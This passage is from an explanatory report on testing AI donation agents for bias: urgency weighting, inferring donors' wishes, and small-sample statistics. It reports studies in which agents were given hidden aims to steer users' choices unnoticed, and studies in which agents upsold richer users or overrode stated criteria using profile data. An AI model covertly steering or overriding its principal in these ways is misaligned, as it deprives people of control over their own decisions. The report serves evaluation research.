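| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |

The total exceeded the sum for only two of the five models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3. GPT-5.4's excess is well within the margin of error. Gemini-3's is not, but it nearly disappeared on a second set of students (a total of 0.140 against a sum of 0.113). In a team of two, without the judge, Gemini-3's total was below the sum (0.497 against 0.704).

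The larger team's design probably explains much of the excess. The team also included a conventional statistical model, whose prediction was final whenever the second agent agreed with it. The judge decided only the cases where they disagreed. When only the second agent was biased, it disagreed with the model more often, but an unbiased judge settled those cases. When only the judge was biased, it had few cases to decide. When both were biased, more cases went to a judge that favoured the same students as the second agent did. This can double a bias even if no agent imitates another.

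Even so, the three-agent team was slightly less biased than a single biased Gemini-3 agent working alone, which scored 0.387. A donor choosing between a team and one agent needs that comparison more than the sum. The tester should run both on the same appeals and look for biases the agents already have as well as planted ones. Wu and colleagues gave every biased agent the same instruction, but real agents may not share the same bias.

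## When giving priority to urgent requests is a bias

A fundraiser can invent a deadline more easily than a donor count, because the giving site keeps the count but the fundraiser writes the text. If agents reward urgent wording, honest fundraisers will have to add it too, and agents will soon be unable to use it to identify urgent requests. Charities whose work has no natural deadline, such as a clinic that treats about the same number of patients every week, would lose money to those that can cite one.

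But an agent that ignored every deadline would keep sending help too late. Seed that arrives after the planting season, for example, is worth little until the following year.

### What waiting costs

Urgency deserves as much weight as the value that waiting would destroy, given what else the budget could do. For an appeal B, this is

value of funding B now = best total if B gets this week's grant − best total if it doesn't

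Suppose a grant to appeal A would help 100 people now or 95 next week. A grant to appeal B would help 60 people now and nobody next week. Each appeal can use only one grant.

If the donor has only one grant to give, it should go to A. B's deadline is real, but meeting it would help 40 fewer people. If the donor has one grant now and another next week, B should go first. Funding B now and A next week would help 155 people. That is 55 more than funding A first, which would help only 100 because next week's grant would come too late to help B.

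| Agent | One grant | One grant now, one next week |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs urgency correctly | A (100 people) | B, then A (155) |
| Overvalues urgency | B (60) | B, then A (155) |
| Undervalues urgency | A (100) | A first (100) |

A tester needs both cases, because a test with a single grant won't reveal that an agent undervalues urgency, and a test with two grants won't reveal that an agent overvalues it.

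If the next grant arrives with probability p, funding B first helps 60 + 95p people on average, so B should go first when p is above about 42% (40/95). That probability is well above 42% for a donor with a standing monthly budget and below it for someone making a single gift. An agent that doesn't know which kind of donor it works for can only choose the right order by luck.

Whether to fund B first also depends on the other appeals. If an appeal C would help 90 people in either week, funding A now and C next week helps 190 people, while funding B now and A next week helps 155. B's deadline is still real, but the donor now has better uses for both grants.

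Doubts about a deadline may matter little. With two grants and only A and B to choose from, A should go first only if the agent is more than about 92% sure that B's deadline is false, because making A wait means five fewer people get help, while missing a real deadline means 60 fewer do. An agent that funds an appeal with a dubious deadline may therefore be choosing sensibly.

### People who choose the task that expires

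People sometimes pick a worse task because it will expire sooner. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports five experiments designed to rule out good reasons for doing so, such as that the urgent task is easier or pays out sooner, or that people plan to do the important task afterwards. *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance* (Wu, 2024) describes one design, in which participants chose between two identical tasks, one labelled urgent that paid 12 cents and one without that label that paid 16 cents. They had ample time for either, so the deadline gave them no reason to accept less, as in the single-grant case, yet many chose the 12 cents.

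Another version paid in chocolates. One task earned three Hershey's Kisses and expired in 10 minutes, and the other earned five and expired in 24 hours. *Mere Urgency Effect*, from the marketing newsletter Why We Buy, reports that 31.3% of people chose the smaller reward, compared with 13.3% of a control group that had no deadlines. The deadlines therefore changed the choice of about 18 people in every 100, and more than two thirds still chose the larger reward.

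Zhu and her colleagues think people attend to the time left instead of the payoff. Consistent with this, reminding participants of the payoffs as they chose weakened the effect, and people who felt generally busy showed a stronger effect (Ercolano, 2018, *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines*).

There seems to be no published replication of the effect. FORRT's atlas of replication attempts covers 38 findings from the *Journal of Consumer Research*, which published the effect, but not this one. Of those 38, 24 have a failed replication and no successful one, although researchers may be more likely to retest findings they already doubt. A broader project by Zwaan, Nosek, Errington and others gives a fairer base rate. It retested 164 papers published in the social and behavioural sciences between 2009 and 2018, and about half replicated.

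Other experiments have found the opposite tendency. Wu built a game in which players ordered six tasks, each worth some points and available only until its deadline. They had too little time to finish all six, and their bonus depended on their points. Doing the most urgent task first would have earned 85% of the best possible score on average, and doing the most valuable first would have earned 82%. The players tended to choose the valuable tasks and often let urgent ones expire. Wu suggests that people focused on points because the tasks were hypothetical and took no real effort.

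The game is closer to the two-grant case, since a player who finishes an expiring task can still do another one afterwards. Players who arranged all six tasks in advance earned a median of 90% of the points, compared with 81% for those who picked one task at a time. But Wu excluded players who mostly scored below chance, and 57 of the 81 excluded were planners, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of planning. It still suggests an easy variation for testing agents, in which they plan a whole month's gifts at once instead of deciding each week.

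High time pressure can also make people less likely to choose time-limited offers. LSE's *Shoppers under pressure shun time-limited offers* reports this effect in an experiment where people chose from a sequence of prices. There was reason to expect a bias towards these offers instead, because a shopper who rejects one may later regret it.

### What language models do with urgency

No published study appears to have tested how urgency alone affects the way an AI agent divides a budget. *FairFund-Bench* is the closest allocation test, but it varies the cause of need rather than how soon help must arrive. Its prompts also ask models to judge "funding priority", which could mean either who should get help first or who should get the most.

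The best measurements of how urgent wording affects models come from shopping experiments. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two matched products, added a sales message to one and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. The price difference at that point measures how much the message is worth to the model. When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the product marked "Only a few left in stock" in 95% of trials, but this preference was weak enough that raising the product's price by 1.6%, about two dollars on $130 headphones, cancelled it. It took a 12.9% increase to cancel the effect of a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen the product.

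Buecheler and colleagues compared six models and found that a scarcity message was worth at most 2% to any of them. GPT-4o valued even a neutral factual sentence at 2.0%, so it may have favoured the scarce product just because its description was longer. Claude Sonnet avoided the scarce product, choosing it in 19% of equal-price trials. Allouah and colleagues also found that a low-stock label did little. However, Buecheler and colleagues tested only one scarcity sentence, and low stock is not quite the same as a deadline. Cherep and colleagues did include a deadline in their shopping tests ("available only for the next hour"), but their main estimates average it with nine other messages.

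In negotiations, urgent wording had a larger effect. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) had agents bargain under a deadline. Some saw the remaining time in numbers at every turn, while others saw only a reminder that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency. Agents given the reminder completed more deals, even though it contained less information. Hurrying made sense because time really was running out, and the reminder was an instruction to the agents rather than a seller's claim. A donation agent might respond quite differently to the same words in an appeal.

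Urgent wording can also change how much work a model does. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), models gave shorter answers when the prompt expressed urgency. Their accuracy barely changed on two easier sets of questions and rose for five of six models on a hard set. But test questions usually contain all the information needed to answer them, while an agent choosing between appeals may have to look up what it needs. If urgent wording makes the agent do less work, it might choose without checking the delivery records.

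Sometimes a model should hurry. *Late but Valuable* (2026) compared fast answers with slower, reasoned ones in accept-or-reject decisions about a simulated process. Reasoning raised the average value of the outcome by 0.123 with 60 seconds available, but by only 0.005 with 2.1 seconds, because nearly half the reasoned answers came too late. If a donor's agent has until Friday to decide, the deadline doesn't justify skipping a check that takes a few seconds.

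### Recognising urgency and weighing it

An agent can misjudge how urgent a need is, or judge it correctly and give it the wrong weight. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated these errors in medical triage. They asked each model how likely a patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, whether to send the patient to an emergency department. If missing an emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the model should send the patient when

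probability of an emergency > 1 / (1 + r)

The threshold is about 17% when r = 5 and about 9% when r = 10. Yamin and colleagues could work out the r that best explained a model's behaviour by comparing its probabilities with its recommendations.

The study followed a finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of clear emergencies and sent about 10% of other patients to hospital unnecessarily. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it, was good at ranking patients by risk. The models tested gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability of being an emergency than a randomly chosen other case 95 to 99% of the time. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without increasing unnecessary referrals. Much of the problem therefore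 seems to lie in how the model weighs missed emergencies against unnecessary visits, but not all of it, because the service also caught fewer emergencies than the model's own probabilities would have allowed.

When the prompt gave no priorities, the implied ratio r varied widely between models and changed with the amount of reasoning. Most capable models followed a stated ratio closely. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but by less than instructed, and the smallest models hardly adjusted without reasoning. So a donor who writes down how much a missed deadline matters should check that the agent complies. An important difference from giving is that each triage case was a separate decision, so sending one patient to hospital did not use up another's place.

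A model can fail to recognize urgency because of the language a message is written in, which would matter to charities working abroad. In an example from *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), a model rated a gas leak as critical when the message was in English, low in urgency in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic. People who speak different languages mostly agreed about the urgency of such messages. One example doesn't show how often the model makes this mistake, but a tester whose agent reads appeals in several languages should include translations of the same appeal.

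### Crossing words, deadlines and losses

A test of urgency should vary four features of appeal B separately, while A stays the same.

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Plain | "URGENT: please act now" |
| Deadline | Appeal stays open | Appeal closes on Friday |
| Loss from waiting | One fewer person helped | Nobody helped |
| Benefit now | 60 people | 120 people |

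A request's deadline doesn't always show whether waiting would do harm. A charity can close an appeal on Friday and open an identical one on Monday, in which case waiting does almost no harm. But a family facing eviction on Friday needs the rent by then, even if its appeal has no closing date.

The four features give 16 versions, and the tester runs each with one grant and with two. The donor's brief tells the agent how many people each grant would help in each week, so that urgent wording adds no information. The right choice for this week's grant is then:

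| | B helps 60 now | B helps 120 now |
|---|---|---|
| One grant | A | B |
| Two grants, B loses one person by waiting | A | A |
| Two grants, B loses everyone by waiting | B | B |

If the agent has one grant to give, it should choose between the two appeals only by how much benefit the grant would bring. If it has two grants, both appeals will get money, so it should first fund the one that would lose more by waiting. The appeals' wording and closing dates never change the right answer, so any effect they have is a bias. The tester should also shuffle the order of the appeals, because a preference for the first one listed could be mistaken for a bias toward urgency.

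The agent must be able to hold money back, because this can be the best choice even when nothing is wrong with the appeals. With one grant to give, waiting a week means A would help only five fewer people, so the agent should wait if there is more than about a 9% chance that an appeal helping 150 people will turn up. How the tester offers this option can affect the agent's choices. Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023) found in *Save More Today or Tomorrow* that offering people "now" and "later" side by side signals that acting isn't urgent. If agents draw the same inference, a "give later" button next to each appeal could hide a bias towards urgency. It is safer to tell the agent in the general instructions that it may wait, and to leave this out of some runs to see what changes.

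Some deadlines should be false, and the agent should be able to discover this. For example, the charity's page could show that it has already extended its "final" deadline four times, while in other runs the page confirms the date. The numbers of people helped should also give the agent a reason to check. In the original example, funding B first helps only five fewer people if the deadline is false. Suppose instead that A would help 100 people now but only 60 next week. Funding B first then helps 120 people in total, whereas funding A first helps 100 if the deadline is real and 160 if it is false. The tester logs whether the agent opened the page before paying and whether it changed the funding order after reading it.

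The tester can find out where a bias arises by reusing the two questions from the triage study and leaving next week's figures out of the brief. In one session the agent estimates the chance that B's need will lapse within a week, and in another it makes the payments. If adding "URGENT" raises the estimate, the agent is treating the word as evidence. If the estimate stays the same but B gets more money, the word is affecting the choice in some other way.

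The size of the bias is the extra benefit that an appeal not marked urgent needs before the agent chooses it as often as an urgent one. Following Buecheler and colleagues, the tester starts with two appeals that would each help 100 people whichever week they were funded, marks one as urgent, and then raises the number of people the other would help. Suppose the agent has one grant and picks the unmarked appeal 35% of the time when it would help 110 people, and 60% of the time when it would help 120. A straight line between these points crosses 50% at 116, so the word "urgent" affects this agent's choice as much as helping about 16% more people, when it should have no effect.

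When waiting does cause a loss, the correct figure depends on the budget. In the example with A and B, a donor with one grant should fund A if it would help more people than the 60 B would help. With two grants, suppose that waiting always reduces the number of people A helps by 5%. The donor should then fund A first only if it would help more than 1,200 people, because 5% of 1,200 is 60, the number of people who would lose B's help if B waited. An agent that requires a huge extra benefit from A may therefore be right when there are two grants but badly biased when there is only one.

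The tester also needs runs with two appeals that make no claim of urgency, one of which would help 10% more people. In the shopping study, when one of two identical products cost 10% more, GPT-4o chose the more expensive one only 1% of the time, but Amazon's Nova Micro chose it 44% of the time. When price has so little effect on a model's choices, a sales message can seem to be worth a large price difference. Similarly, a donation agent would seem to put a high value on urgency if the number of people a grant would help had little effect on its choices.

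## Telling the agent's bias from the principal's wishes

An agent that always gives a donor's money to flood appeals first may be overvaluing urgency. Or it may have read in the donor's emails that a flood once destroyed the donor's house, and concluded that the donor would want flood victims helped quickly. The payments are the same either way, so a tester who judges the agent by the principal's aims has to find out whether it is following the donor's wishes or its own assumptions.

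People who defend this kind of inference point out that nobody can write an instruction for every case. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the economists Imas, Lee and Misra treat a prompt as an incomplete contract with gaps that the agent has to fill. A good human assistant fills such gaps using what they know about their employer, and an agent that asked about every gap would save its principal little work.

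Critics reply that the agent may fill the gaps with assumptions the principal would reject. Priyanshu and colleagues call the result "adversarial delegation", because the personal information that makes an agent useful also lets it act against the person who supplied it. They object even when the agent guesses correctly, because someone whose emails mention a pension account did not share that fact to help an agent choose a flight. Some assumptions don't come from the principal. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether agents analyzed the same election data differently when it was labeled American, labeled Venezuelan or given no country. The record of a decision rarely includes the beliefs behind it.

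The principal may also have no relevant wish that the agent could infer. If a donor has never thought about whether a month of food is worth more than a week of shelter, the agent's choice between them can neither match nor contradict the donor's view. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looked for cases in which users could be handing over moral judgements or value-laden decisions.

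Both sides can accept that a clear instruction should override a guess, and a tester can measure whether it does.

### Crossing profiles with instructions

A profile is everything besides the instruction that the agent can learn about the principal, such as emails, past gifts and occupation. The tester gives the same instruction with different profiles, then the same profile with different instructions. One instruction states a criterion so clear that the profile should not matter. Runs with no profile show what the agent does by default.

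Suppose the profiles belong to an auditor who often praises tidy accounts and a nurse who often praises small village clinics. The open instruction is "Help people in need as much as possible", and the explicit one is "Buy as many food parcels as possible and consider nothing else". As before, appeal one sells parcels for 10 dollars, appeal two for 12.50 and the rest for 20, and no appeal can use more than 500 dollars. Appeal one has audited accounts and appeal two does not, so the explicit instruction requires giving exactly half the money to audited appeals. These invented figures show the share that four agents give them:

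| Agent | Open, no profile | Open, auditor | Open, nurse | Explicit, auditor | Explicit, nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers wishes, obeys the criterion | 60% | 80% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Keeps its own default, obeys the criterion | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Infers wishes, overrides the criterion | 60% | 80% | 30% | 75% | 35% |
| Keeps its own default, overrides the criterion | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

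The profile effect is the difference between the auditor's figure and the nurse's under the same instruction. Under the open instruction, it is 50 points for both agents that infer wishes, so a test with only that instruction can't distinguish the agent that obeys from the one that overrides. Under the explicit instruction, the effect falls to zero for the agent that obeys but only to 40 points for the one that overrides, which buys at most 82.5 parcels for either donor instead of 90. The agent in the last row has no profile effect under either instruction, so the tester can catch it only by comparing its 75% with the 50% that the criterion requires.

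A profile effect under the open instruction shows that the agent responds to the profile, but not that it guesses the donor's wishes correctly. Many auditors, for example, may have no preference for charities with audited accounts. To check the guesses, the tester must have real donors write down their preferred allocations beforehand, then compare the agent's loss with and without access to each donor's profile. If access raises the loss for many donors, the agent is applying a stereotype.

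Hua and Innes (2025), in *AI as an Agent*, registered a similar experiment on dividing money but have not yet published results. ChatGPT will divide a sum between two people on behalf of one of them. Hua and Innes will vary how much ChatGPT's stated objective favours that person, and whether that person has shown a preference for a fair or a selfish split.

### Dearer flights for richer travellers

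In the largest test of this kind, Priyanshu and colleagues ran 325,000 shopping experiments in which agents based on 13 models recommended flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes in computer science. Each kind of purchase had 200 options at fixed prices. The users were 32 invented people, all called Alex, one for each combination of five two-way attributes: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The agent made five recommendations each time, and the researchers compared their average price for rich and poor users who had made the same request.

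Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every kind of purchase that produced usable results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap relative to the spread of its recommendations. Its recommendations for richer users cost $198 more for a flight and $284 more a month for insurance. For GPT-5.5, the gaps were $92 for a flight and $122 a month for insurance.

When users stated no preference about price, agents recommended flights and insurance plans about 36 percentile points higher in the price ranking for a rich user than in runs without a profile, and about 2 points lower for a poor user. Priyanshu and colleagues see this as agents upselling rich users. The drop for poor users may be small partly because agents that already recommend cheap options to users without a profile have little room to go lower.

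The 32 Alexes have no wishes to check against, so these gaps can't show whose preference the agents were following. The request for the cheapest flight is better evidence.

| Model | Flight price gap, average over four kinds of request | Gap when the user asks for the cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 198 dollars | 20 dollars |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 177 dollars | 208 dollars |
| GPT-5 | 107 dollars | 21 dollars |

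Claude Opus 4.8 has the worst result in the first column, but it mostly stopped basing recommendations on the user's wealth once the user had said what mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to do so. When users asked for the cheapest flight, it recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, although a quarter of the flights cost less than about $200. Models rarely told the user that they had considered factors other than price.

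When users asked for a flight under 200 dollars instead of the "cheapest" flight, the gap nearly vanished for most of the capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that an agent with a profile takes "cheapest" to mean cheap for someone like this user. A donor might therefore do better to ask for charities that spend "no more than 13 dollars per parcel" than for "cost-effective" ones, and a tester should include both wordings.

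### What hiding personal details changed

Some users would rather hide their finances from an agent than argue with it about price. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked the financial attribute, the flight gap fell to between −$11 and $17 across the 13 models.

The design guaranteed this result. Every rich Alex has a poor twin with the same job, health, life events and neighbourhood. With finances blocked, the agent sees the same profile for both twins, so only chance can make its recommendations differ. Chance can evidently produce gaps of up to 17 dollars, which makes the 20 and 21 dollar gaps in the table hard to distinguish from zero. For real people, jobs and neighbourhoods correlate with wealth. An agent that can't see a user's bank balance might still recommend more expensive flights to executives, and this measure would not detect it.

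Hiding the user's job from the agent made the wealth gap larger. For GPT-5.5, the insurance gap rose 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. The flight gap rose in 12 of the 13 models. The increases have a simpler explanation than the workarounds Priyanshu and colleagues attribute to the models. Half of the rich users have low-paid jobs, which make them look less rich, and when the job is hidden the agent sees only their wealth.

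The gap also shrank with more information in runs where the agents had no profile and had to learn about the user from an inbox of ten emails, two for each attribute. Claude Opus 4.8's flight gap was $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could open all ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when limited to two, opened both financial emails in 97% of runs. An agent with a little personal information can therefore be more biased than one with a lot, so a tester has to use the same access settings as the donor.

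These were single requests under a neutral general prompt. A real traveller could look at a 336-dollar ticket and ask again.

### One model, opposite biases

The same agent can appear biased towards audited appeals when it acts for one principal and against them when it acts for another. In the invented example, a tester who used only the auditor's account would report that the agent favours audited appeals by 20 points over its default, while a tester who used only the nurse's account would report a 30-point bias against them.

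Different wishes cause some of these reversals, but different wording can cause them too. Imas and colleagues separated the two by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry, one set for buying and one for selling. A seller without a deal could trade the car in for 18,000 dollars, and a buyer without one would pay a dealer 22,000, so each pair of agents was dividing 4,000 dollars. Participants earned more when their agents won a larger share, and they could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their instructions.

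When agents haggled for people, the results varied at least as much as when people haggled for themselves, and they differed depending on who had written the instructions. If instructions made little difference, the results would have varied only as much as repeated runs of one prompt do. The writers' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents never saw those characteristics. A numerical summary of the prompts' text explained 63%. Using more advanced models made little difference.

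Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own objective. Two donors could both want as many parcels as possible, but one might add "make sure it's legit". That donor's agent may then favour audited accounts while the other's doesn't, even though both donors use the same model and want the same thing. The tester can check whether the wording is the cause by swapping the two instructions between the donors' profiles and seeing whether the preference for audited accounts moves with the instruction.

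A principal's beliefs can also reverse an agent's conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned personas with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, in fields from political science to biology. An agent that learns from past emails that its donor distrusts large charities might find reasons to distrust them too.

Instructions mattered much less in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where Claude agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once the analysis accounted for asking price, aggressiveness had no significant effect. An asking price is also an instruction, so the higher asking prices may have raised the sale prices, or these sellers may have owned better things.

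### Whether the principal would notice

Project Deal also gives some evidence on whether people can tell when an agent serves them badly. In two of its four parallel markets, each person's agent was randomly assigned to run on Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, and the median price in the market was $12. People rated the deals about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is fair to both parties.

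Anthropic concludes that people didn't seem to notice the disadvantage, but the rankings are less clear. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, which is consistent with both chance and a moderate ability to tell the models apart. One principal would surely have noticed that his agent, which had inferred his taste correctly, bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

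Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested more directly whether people detect an agent's preferences. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, evaluating an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommending whether to expand or end the programme. The work involved four choices between defensible methods. According to Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, one was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent.

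In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip decided which side the agent would favour on each choice, and the participants didn't know this. A hidden prompt told the agent to stay honest, never falsify data and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

Participants chose the option the agent supported 86% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. The agent's support raised an option's chance of being chosen from 14% to 86%, an attribute effect of 72 percentage points. People who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other side.

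The agent's view on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But its randomly assigned views on the four methods were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdagdelen and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence. It suggests that an agent can shape a decision more through how the options are judged than through which option it favors. A donation agent that settles on "parcels per dollar" or "people reached in the poorest district" as its measure may have decided most of the allocation before the donor sees a charity's name.

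More than half of the participants later rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The rest may still have been aware of its influence. When people are asked why they measured yield per hectare, they normally give a reason and may not think to add who suggested it. Either way, a tester who reads such explanations can't tell that the agent was involved.

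Following the agent was also reasonable. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. It also reports that neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced deference. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals worked on a data-science hiring test with an agent, and the experts more often broke the task down and scrutinised the agent's output. This seems to conflict with the finding on deference, but scrutiny catches invalid work, and when both options are defensible, an expert can check everything the agent did and find nothing wrong.

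### What a donor's approval is worth

Approval is evidence that an allocation was unbiased only if donors approve unbiased allocations more often than biased ones. An experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues gives a rough idea of the difference. They had 233 people consult an AI adviser about purchases or personal problems. Some advisers were neutral, and others had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, in some cases with added persuasion tactics. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the hidden aim shifted preferences about purchases by up to 38 percentage points. 87% of people called the steering adviser without the added tactics helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

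Suppose a donor initially thinks an agent is equally likely to be neutral or steering. By these figures, the donor is only 1.12 times as likely to find the agent helpful if it is neutral (97.5/86.8), so finding it helpful raises the chance of neutrality from 50% to 53%. The donor is about five times as likely not to find it helpful if it is steering (13.2/2.5), which would raise the chance of steering from 50% to 84%. The 84% is very imprecise because it depends on the few people who didn't find the neutral adviser helpful. Still, a tester should take a donor's complaint much more seriously than a donor's satisfaction.

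The figures from the trial on analysts may not apply to donations. The analysts chose statistical methods for an invented cooperative, with none of their own money at stake, and an agent spent an hour arguing for its side. Donors may care deeply about which cause they support and stick with it. But many know less about charities than the analysts knew about statistics, spend two minutes reading a list and never see the rejected appeals, which could make them defer more to an agent. The trial also measured influence where neither option was wrong, whereas an agent that overpays for food parcels does measurable damage that a donor could catch by checking the prices.

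A tester can adapt the trial to donation agents to measure how informative approval is. Donors first write down how they would divide the 1,000 dollars. The tester then shows half of them the agent's real proposal and the other half a copy in which 300 dollars has moved from an appeal the donor favoured to one the donor left out. If 90% approve the real proposal and 86% approve the altered one, approval is almost no evidence about bias. In some runs the tester leaves out the agent's written reasons. If approval of the altered proposal drops sharply in those runs, the reasons were persuading donors to approve, and the tester should collect approvals without them.

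## How much a small live deployment can show

Suppose a donor lets an agent make one gift a week on zooidfund. After ten weeks, eight of the ten gifts have gone to documented appeals, and the donor wonders whether the agent favours such appeals. Several of the live trials described earlier recorded about ten decisions or fewer, so the same arithmetic applies to them.

### The interval around eight out of ten

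If the agent kept giving under the same conditions for years, some long-run share of its gifts would go to documented appeals. The observed 80% is an estimate of that share, and the Wilson interval gives a range for it:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.8), n is the number of gifts (10), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 49% to 94%, so the agent might pick documented appeals anywhere from about half the time to nearly always.

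Many testers use a simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 55% to 105% here. The upper end is impossible, and the lower end seems to rule out an even split, which the Wilson interval allows. The simpler formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many observations roughly follow a bell curve, but this test has only ten observations. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests in which they knew the true value. Even with 100 observations, the simpler formula's 95% intervals contained that value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For eight out of ten, a Bayesian interval that starts with every share equally likely gives 48% to 94%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

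*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results in small tests, and strongly advises against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 observations. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results. If all ten gifts had gone to documented appeals, every new sample would also be ten out of ten, and the interval would have zero width. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations, so it could not be used to analyse this donor's results.

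### What the agent had to choose from

The donor can't tell whether eight of ten gifts is a lot without knowing what share of the eligible appeals had documents. The table shows how often an agent that ignored documents would still give eight or more gifts to documented appeals.

| Share of eligible appeals with documents | Chance of eight or more |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 70% | 38% |

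The same eight gifts could therefore easily occur by chance with one list but would be very unlikely to with another. If the share changes from week to week, the donor can add up the weekly shares to get the expected number. For example, five weeks at 90% and five at 50% give an expected seven documented gifts out of ten.

The donor needs to decide carefully which appeals count as eligible. Suppose 30% of all appeals on the platform have documents, but the donor's agent funds only medical emergencies, where hospital letters are common and the share is 70%. A donor who used the platform-wide figure would treat an ordinary result as near-proof that the agent prefers appeals with documents. Counting only the appeals the agent opened could hide a real preference, because the agent may have favoured documents when it decided what to open. The donor should therefore calculate the share with documents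 among all suitable appeals and among those the agent opened. If instead 30% of the suitable appeals had documents but 70% of the opened ones did, the preference probably arose before the agent read anything in full.

A high share of documented appeals in the eligible pool doesn't show that the agent is unbiased either. Suppose 70% of eligible appeals have documents and the agent picks documented ones 90% of the time, so its odds of picking one are nearly four times what they would be under random selection. It would still give eight or fewer of its ten gifts to documented appeals 26% of the time. If only 30% have documents, eight gifts to documented appeals show that documents and funding go together, but the documented groups may also do better work, which could explain why they were funded.

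### Why ten decisions may count as two

The calculations so far treat the ten gifts as independent, like ten tosses of a coin. But one model made all of them, following one set of instructions from one donor. If the donor wants to learn about AI agents in general, the last nine gifts add little to the first, because they mostly provide the same information about this one agent.

The within-agent correlation, ρ, measures this repetition. It is the part of the total variation that lies between agents:

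ρ = variance between agents / (variance between agents + variance within agents)

A correlation of about 0.5 would arise if half of all agents picked documented appeals 85% of the time and the other half picked them 15% of the time. A donor could tell fairly clearly from ten gifts which kind of agent they have, but would learn almost nothing about how common each kind is.

To find out how much the correlation costs, testers use the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. For B decisions per agent, it is

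design effect = 1 + (B − 1) × ρ

With ten decisions and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the ten decisions carry as much information as about 1.8 independent ones (10/5.5). Using 1.8 instead of 10 in the Wilson formula gives a rough interval of 21% to 98%. More gifts from the same agent would hardly help, because at this correlation any number of them carries no more information than two independent gifts.

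Published correlations are often higher than 0.5. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge each answer in a set ten times. On the balanced part of the test, correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on programming tasks. Both studies repeated the same task, whereas the donor's agent faces a somewhat different list each week, which could make its decisions less alike. The 0.5 is only an example, and a tester would have to measure the real correlation by running several agents.

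A donor who cares only about this particular agent can learn more from its gifts. Ten decisions by an unchanged agent on ten fresh lists may well count as ten independent observations. The decisions are less independent if the agent remembers its past gifts, since it may repeat them, or if the lists overlap, since an appeal that stays open for a month can appear on four of them.

### How many decisions a test needs

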